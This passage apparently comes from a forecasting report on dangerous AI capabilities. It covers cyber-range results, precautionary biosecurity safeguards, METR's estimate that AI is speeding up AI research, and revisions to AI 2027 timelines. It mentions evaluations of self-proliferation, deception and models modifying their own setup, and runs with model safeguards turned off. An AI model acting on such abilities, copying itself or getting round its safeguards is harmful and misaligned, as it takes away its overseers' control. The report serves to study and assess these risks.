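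A later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts. That increase could be luck, but the later version also finished a second range in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before. A model can therefore gain a dangerous ability between versions that share the same name.

These networks were easy targets because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

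AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers the hardest so far, a network with stronger security controls and no planted route in. Both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of the first Astra, failed every time. So within eight months, forecasters had much less reason to believe, as they could in April, that only weak networks were at risk. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

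The number of real attacks will also depend on defenders. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that Mythos has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. If software makers learn of these before attackers do, they can fix them, so the same ability that could help attackers can also prevent attacks.

Developers can restrict access to their own models, but not to models that anyone can download. According to AISI, the leading downloadable models now trail closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, a downloadable model with the abilities of the first Astra, released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. Those dates matter more than Astra's own release date for forecasting harm from people whose access no company can cut off.

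### Google DeepMind's forecasts of 2024

Developers commissioned forecasts for such tests while their models still failed most of them. In March 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which tested Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and running copies of itself), and whether a model could reason about and modify its own setup. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

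DeepMind also asked professional forecasters when models would score highly on these tests. For many of the abilities, the median date fell between 2025 and 2029. Progress in hacking has been more consistent with the early part of that range. AISI reported that no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. AISI's exercises differ from DeepMind's, so this is only an indirect check on the hacking forecasts, and it doesn't apply to those for persuasion or self-proliferation.

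Even so, the 2024 forecasts look better than the virology forecasts, at least for hacking. They were meant only to estimate when models would get high scores on particular tests, and a company still had to decide what such a score would mean for safety.

### From "no sign" to "cannot rule it out"

Gemini 1.0's results indicated fairly clearly that it was not dangerous. Most biology results at the time pointed the same way, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to give a novice expert-level help. In a post on the lessons of the Active Site trial, METR (2026) explains that this reasoning no longer applied once models outscored experts on most of the biology benchmarks. High scores remove the simplest argument that a model is safe, though they do not prove that it is dangerous.

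Anthropic reached that point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It said it had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights. It did rule out that the model had reached the next threshold. Its planning trial with Opus 4 had found an uplift of 2.5, half the level in Vaccaro and colleagues' example.

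The uncertainty itself can force such a decision. Suppose a company's rule is to add safeguards unless the top of a trial's 95% interval is below 5. A trial estimates an uplift of 2.5, and its interval extends by a factor of 2.5 in each direction, up to 6.25, so the company must add safeguards. If a trial of the same model had four times as many participants and gave the same estimate, the interval would be half as wide on a logarithmic scale and would end at about 4, so the rule would not require safeguards.

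A company can also stop ruling out a dangerous ability because a test has saturated or because the company has become more cautious. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. They also describe arguments a company can make for releasing a model, including that the model lacks the ability and that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it. A company that says "we cannot rule it out" gives up the first argument and relies on the second.

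Forecasters should treat a company's announcement of precautionary safeguards as evidence that its model has a dangerous ability, but as weaker evidence than a finding that the model has it. The announcement is weaker evidence when the company is more cautious, because such a company is more likely to add safeguards to a model below the danger threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 10% chance of being over the threshold, and a cautious company would add safeguards 95% of the time if the model were over it and 40% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, so the announcement raises the forecast to 21%. If the company instead reports that it has demonstrated the ability, which it would do 60% of the time for a model over the threshold and 2% of the time for one below it, the ratio is 30 and the forecast rises to 77%.

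The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, found at most a modest benefit for novices. That doesn't make Anthropic's precaution a mistake, since the results came out nine months after the decision and the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI made a similar announcement about Astra's cyber abilities, but soon concluded that the model did meet the threshold. A forecaster who recorded both announcements as crossings would probably have dated the biological danger too early, but ignoring both would have meant missing Astra's crossing.

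Companies will often have to make release decisions before good evidence exists. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used at each release can still be trusted. This approach works only if a company can tighten safeguards after a trial, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

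A quicker trial may answer a narrower question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, to find out how much risk the model would add to what was already available. The trial compared how well novices could plan the making of a dangerous virus with Beam and with an existing model, Kimi K3. It had no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Even a precise finding that the two models gave equal help would not show whether that help was enough to be dangerous. If Kimi K3 were already over a danger threshold, Beam could be over it too and still add little risk by this measure.

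## Is AI speeding up AI research, and do test scores show it?

A trend line fitted to past models projects forward the pace at which people improved them. If models now speed up the development of their successors, that pace is too slow, and forecasts based on it will tend to predict every danger later than it arrives.

Suppose a forecaster knows how long a milestone would take at the old pace, then learns that progress has become twice as fast. The new date depends on how long the speed-up lasts and whether it grows.

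| Wait at the old pace | Twice as fast for one year, then back to the old pace | Twice as fast from now on | Twice as fast now, with the speed-up doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 9 months |
| 4 years | 3 years | 2 years | 15 months |
| 8 years | 7 years | 4 years | 23 months |

In the last column, the pace after t years is 2 × 2ᵗ times the old pace. Total progress by then equals 2(2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2 years of progress at the old pace, so four years' worth takes about 15 months.

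The three cases differ by only three months for a milestone two years away, but by five years for one eight years away. Forecasters therefore need to know what caused the speed-up when they predict distant dates.

Forecasters can also easily count a speed-up twice. A doubling time fitted to 2026 models already includes whatever AI contributed that year, so they shouldn't increase the pace again to account for that contribution.

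### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

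METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From METR's chart, dprkay estimates the later rate at 29 points a year, which would put the earlier rate at about 15.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase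 look larger than it was.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this partly on METR's strongest evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

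Readers who trust METR's judgment can therefore treat "about twice" as better supported than it would be by the benchmark alone, while those who don't are left with a range from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. There is some reason to trust METR, since it disclosed the redactions and reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future.

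How much the assessment should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Mowshowitz already believed that progress had roughly doubled, and made only minor changes to his forecast. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the same finding should have changed his forecast much more.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but far less certain about the 80% figure. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

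AI probably did not start the acceleration. METR thinks other factors had a large role in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports that Anthropic interviewed the people involved in the spring 2026 jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview and also credited human research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, where "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the estimate partly relies on ratings by Claude itself. Even so, because the share was so small in February, AI is unlikely to have caused a change that began the previous autumn.

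*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a good rival explanation for the recent speedup in Anthropic's scores. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. In a comment on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first change and AI assistance caused the second, one might expect a company to have had both by now and to be improving four times as fast as it originally did, but neither company's scores show that.

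On this account, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice its old level or fall back, whereas it should keep rising if AI is the cause. METR's data cannot yet distinguish between these explanations, although *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. If both used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for AI explaining only part of the acceleration, she uses a range of two to three times.

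Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computers to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in the sense that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experimental compute)

If compute grows as before, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much effective labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She writes that if the help keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

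Her tenfold figure is close to the average from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is weak support, because METR ran the polls by counting emoji reactions and treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

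### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second sign of acceleration comes from another company and a different kind of measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the loss falls by 0.1, the model typically gives the right token about 10% more probability than before.

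In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. On those lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. It fell more in the nine months after February than in the three years before.

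This doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to reason and use tools. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 was of this kind, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The ratio is also large partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. If it had fallen by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would give a ratio of 3.5.

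The unusually slow years also suggest a cause other than AI for the later speedup. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. A few larger training runs could then have made up the lost progress quickly. If so, loss should fall more slowly once models have caught up.

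AI may have begun to contribute later. When asked about ideas behind the first Astra, OpenAI researchers credited them to people, but they told the company that its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. So the faster pace at OpenAI, as at Anthropic, probably began with human work, and AI's share of the work seems to have grown since.

The data come from a small sample of code. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, but that was in 2024, so the change can't easily explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic has since released its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining,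 but has drawbacks as the basis for limits on AI development.

Someone who thinks AI has had no important role needs a separate explanation for each company. Late reasoning training can't explain OpenAI's loss, because the loss doesn't reflect that stage, and OpenAI's pretraining trouble can't explain Anthropic's scores. If each explanation had a 50% chance of being sufficient, and the two were independent, there would be a 25% chance that both were sufficient.

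### What OpenAI's agents finish

A company can look at the work its agents do instead of inferring AI's contribution from the pace of progress. OpenAI published two reports of this kind in 2026. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, appeared in September. It reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

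Neither figure measures how much research sped up. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which allows more experiments with or without agents. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than these measures, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

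The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18. According to The Rundown AI, it found that agents' success rate without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed over those months. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of suitable tasks and 10% of unsuitable ones. If the suitable share of delegated tasks rises from 26% to 72%, overall success rises from 23% to 46% even if the agent doesn't improve. A change in tasks could also hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level work over time, and harder tasks would lower the success rate.

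Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

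### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Naam argues that data like these contradict the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He extrapolates from benchmark scores that the best model on September 1, 2026, should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for real work at Google (about 9 minutes). The factors of 33 and 41 given earlier are smaller because they compare benchmark and real-work horizons for the same models.

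OpenAI's success rates suggest why its internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trends. The last two rows of the table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
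| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks, but in October their success depended less on task length, so the curve of success against length was flatter and reached 80% only at very short tasks. The 80% horizons are rough estimates because they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. Still, they are close to Naam's, and they show that "growing more slowly" describes the 80% horizon much better than the 50% horizon.

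One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The objection has some merit, because Naam converted index scores into horizons instead of using METR's measured horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes in February. If that had doubled every 110 days, the best model would have reached about 4.3 hours by September 1 rather than 26.7. The gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes would then shrink from 133-fold to about 22-fold, which is still very large.

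Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, for instance because the researcher asked for a fix to a problem that doesn't exist. If 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete almost 99% of the others to reach an 80% success rate overall. With the logistic slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples, this would shorten the measured horizon about 33-fold, enough to account for the whole gap between matched models at OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tasks is impossible.

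But the same assumption about impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon by less than a factor of two. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon in October was just over two hours, while Astra's on METR's tasks was about 40 hours, or 18 times as long. Impossible tasks would still leave a gap of about ten-fold unexplained. Some of that may come from staff using weaker models than Astra, or using Astra less carefully than METR does.

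The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but a 33-fold lead is unlikely. That would be about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent pace, and by nostalgebraist's account Anthropic only caught up with OpenAI after late 2025. Anthropic's data can't rule out such a lead, because the company hasn't published comparable success rates. Naam criticizes this lack of openness.

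Naam argues convincingly that time horizons measured on benchmarks badly overstate what a company gets when its staff hand agents their everyday work. His case that AI is failing to speed up research is weaker, because an agent that fails half the time can still save weeks of work if failures are easy to notice and researchers can run several agents at once. His data also don't cover the most capable systems working under the best conditions, which is the case that matters for a first dangerous use.

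### Work that no program can grade

Benchmark tasks can usually be checked automatically, but much of research depends on deciding what is worth doing. METR included some work that requires this judgment in the tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

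AI models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at this work, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Such ratings are hard to turn into a trend because they are coarse and depend on the judges. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

Weak judgment limits how much AI can speed up a researcher. If AI makes a fraction f of someone's work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the person's overall speed-up is

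1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Under this formula, the tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers would require AI to help with more than 90% of researchers' work. That is hard to reconcile with agents that do little high-level planning. METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too high, the share attributed to AI may be too large, or judgment may take up less of a researcher's day than people think. Researchers can also change how they work. One at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. The formula ignores the possibility that running ten experiments partly replaces the judgment needed to pick the best one.

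IFP, a US policy institute, reached a similar view in its 2026 review. It found empirical evidence of rapid progress toward automated AI research, but thought it was much less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities.

Because AI is improving faster at checkable work than at open-ended work, a forecaster should treat each danger separately. Finding software flaws is mostly checkable, so the fast trends apply to it fairly directly. Full automation of AI research also needs judgment, so its date should be later and much less certain. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that the gains in checkable work carry over to judgment and full automation takes about one year, and a 60% chance that they don't and it takes about four. The average is 2.8 years, but automation is unlikely to arrive close to then. A company that planned around that date would be almost two years late in the fast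 case, so it is better to publish both cases with their probabilities.

Partial automation can still make other dangers arrive sooner. An AI that only writes code and runs experiments could speed up the development of a model that finds more software flaws, even if people still choose every research direction.

### Models the public hasn't seen

Public releases show acceleration late. METR included unreleased Anthropic models, dating each by the day it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz explains that with public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once with the Mythos models and otherwise improved at the old rate. The unreleased models changed that conclusion because they continued the faster improvement, and the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

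A general index may also understate how much an internal model adds to research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August document, discusses an unreleased system called Model 2, which was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialized it for internal work. If so, the model that most speeds up development of the next generation could have an unremarkable general score or be missing from public charts.

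When progress speeds up, the same release delay leaves the public further behind. If a company uses a model for four months before releasing it, the public is about 5 AECI points behind at Anthropic's old pace and about 10 at the new one. A steady four-month delay shifts every public data point four months later and doesn't change the slope of the trend. But if companies start holding models back for longer, the public trend will flatten even if internal progress doesn't slow, and forecasters who rely on releases will move their dates later when they should be moving them earlier.

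## How have forecasters revised their dates, and how accurate were they?

Several forecasters publish their dates with their reasons and explain each revision. In 2025 they mostly moved their dates later, and in 2026 they mostly moved them earlier. Some revisions were prompted by new models, and others by new measurements of existing models or changes to the forecasters' calculations.

### From *AI 2027* to the rebuilt model

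The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published the most detailed record of forecast revisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a co-author of the scenario, suggested in April 2025 treating it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. The team kept 2027 partly because he still thought it was the most likely year.

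The table shows how the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland changed. The milestone they were forecasting changed twice, so not all the rows are comparable. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would choose to keep over its human programmers. A "superhuman coder" is a somewhat stronger version.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
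| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December revision came with a new forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The team gave a rough breakdown of the five-year gap, which is based on Lifland's estimates.

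| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate limit | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from AI performing worse than expected, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from correcting flaws in the old model. For example, it implied that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled forever, even though each further improvement is harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help on the way to full coding automation.

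It was therefore mostly a mistake to read the December dates as a verdict on 2025's AI models. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years, because he had already added time to the old forecasting model's result to allow for unknown errors. That model gave December 2028, and he published 2030. The new one gave late 2030, and he again added time and published mid-2032.

### Two revisions in 2026

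In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates one to two years earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to METR's revised time horizons and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizons' current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

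Assuming a constant doubling time gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of three working years. Shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings the date forward by about 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Kokotajlo's median moved somewhat less than the two combined, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because his full model already included faster doublings later on.

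The larger of the two changes was based on both new models and new measurements. METR's revised tasks had made the recent trend steeper even for models months or years old, and the newest models then continued that steeper trend. The smaller change was based on a judgment about a single model, whose measured horizon METR had already cut once.

The August revision was smaller. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their dates as slightly earlier and their methods as much better. They had worried that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so they added two other ways to forecast it, from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI). The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

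months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But current uplift is hard to measure. If it were 1.2, near the top of the range METR found in its second programmer trial, the same formula would give May 2029.

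All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because each forecaster chose the inputs for all three. The team clarified that its dates assume AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so some of the difference from earlier forecasts may reflect a change in what was being forecast.

The headline dates also don't show how little the early part of the forecast moved. Between December and August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved two and a half years earlier, but his 10th percentile stayed at mid-2027. A company preparing safeguards for the possibility of an early arrival would have had no reason to change its schedule.

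### A result with a probability under 4%

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their dates again. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

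All the forecasters now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

A result in the top 4% of a model's predicted range doesn't prove that the model is unsound. If a model makes 20 independent predictions, there is a 56% chance that at least one outcome lands in its top 4%. But the contribution of AI to AI research is central to this model, so this miss wasn't picked out from a long list of predictions. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought the result had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 30% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall from 80% to 35%.

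Much of the error was probably also in the model's estimate of how much AI was already helping, as well as how fast that help would grow. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research by mid-July, a month before the August forecast. In December, the team had decided that its old model overestimated how much AI helped before full coding automation. Lowering that estimate was the largest correction in the rebuild, and it now seems to have gone too far.

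To get new dates, the team kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. This works well if the model is sound and real progress is at the fast end of its range. If the model is missing something, the remaining simulations are those with extreme settings that make up for the gap, and what they predict afterward may be wrong. The team looked into why the original forecast missed but reached no strong conclusions.

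Filtering on exactly 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the model's median for the speed-up had been 1.25 (an invented figure), with a 4% chance of at least 1.7. Suppose also that AI's share is about as uncertain as METR's range for the overall pace (1.3 to 3 times the old pace), and that this range covers 90% of the probability. Weighting the model and the measurement by their precision then gives a speed-up of about 1.4. A forecaster should adopt 1.7 only if they have largely stopped trusting the model.

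Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the 1.7 figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Giving them twice the usual amount would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

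He also restates productivity claims as choices about what a company would give up to keep its best AI. In the model he uses, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than lose that AI. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep frontier AI instead of using GPT-5.2. That implies they work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true overall speedup is somewhat higher. If it were near 20%, there might have been little for the August model to explain.

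The OpenAI survey is a better guide to what researchers value than a count of emoji reactions, but it doesn't settle how much AI speeds up Anthropic, because it comes from a different company and compares new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. Tadepalli's other main point is harder to answer. Even if AI speeds up AI research, an automated researcher might not soon master everything else, so evidence of the speedup supports the forecast for white-collar work much less than the forecast for AI research.

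### Greenblatt lowered his odds, then doubled them

Ryan Greenblatt gave probabilities for fixed deadlines, which makes his revisions easier to check. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 came out in August, he cut this to about 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because the year's results had mostly ruled out a sudden jump, not steady progress.

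He had thought eight-hour horizons plausible by then. Even METR's later, higher figure for GPT-5 was less than half that, so the cut wasn't just a reaction to a low measurement. His forecast of later growth was less accurate. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would have put them at roughly 11 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The November reports put Astra's horizon at about a working week.

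Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) set out his reversal. His chance of full automation by the end of 2028, practically the same deadline, rose to just under 30%. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He wrote that this alone would not have changed his forecast much, since some models are bound to be large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again.

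He had also tested models on huge software projects whose results a computer can easily check. On two of these, which he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He had expected horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put the ratio at around 20. An agent can write its own tests for this kind of work and keep fixing its mistakes until the tests pass. On a hard AI research task, the agents made no more than about a week of progress, because they were poor at finding and choosing good ideas.

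Five days after that post, Greenblatt said in the title of another that he would radically shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos had really made its staff four times as productive. Forecasters who say in advance what evidence would change their minds will find it harder to explain that evidence away later.

His revisions are well within what a rational forecaster might make. Going from 25% to 15% and then to about 29% adds up to 0.03 in the movement test from the section on updating, while someone who starts at 25% should expect a total of 0.19 by the time the question resolves. He described his own numbers as unstable on reflection, so a change of a few points in either direction means little.

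### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. On March 5, she called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

The measured horizon of Opus 4.6 alone would not have justified raising her forecast from 24 to 100 hours. That is about two doublings, whereas the earlier calculation, which weighed the measurement against the trend, moved the estimate by about an eighth of a doubling. But she also had the results on individual long tasks, and reports of agents writing a web browser and a C compiler. METR had also published the revised measurements two weeks after her January forecast, and their recent trends gave 45 or 120 hours by December.

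Her March estimate looks much better than her January one. Astra seems to have reached January's 80th percentile of 40 hours by September. If the longest horizon keeps doubling about every 110 days, as it has recently, it would be roughly 85 hours at the end of the year. METR has since changed its tasks, so this is only a rough check. One result above an 80th percentile is also unsurprising, since it should happen a fifth of the time.

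Her ten other forecasts from January give a broader picture. She scored them with a lot of help from two AI models and published the results in August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

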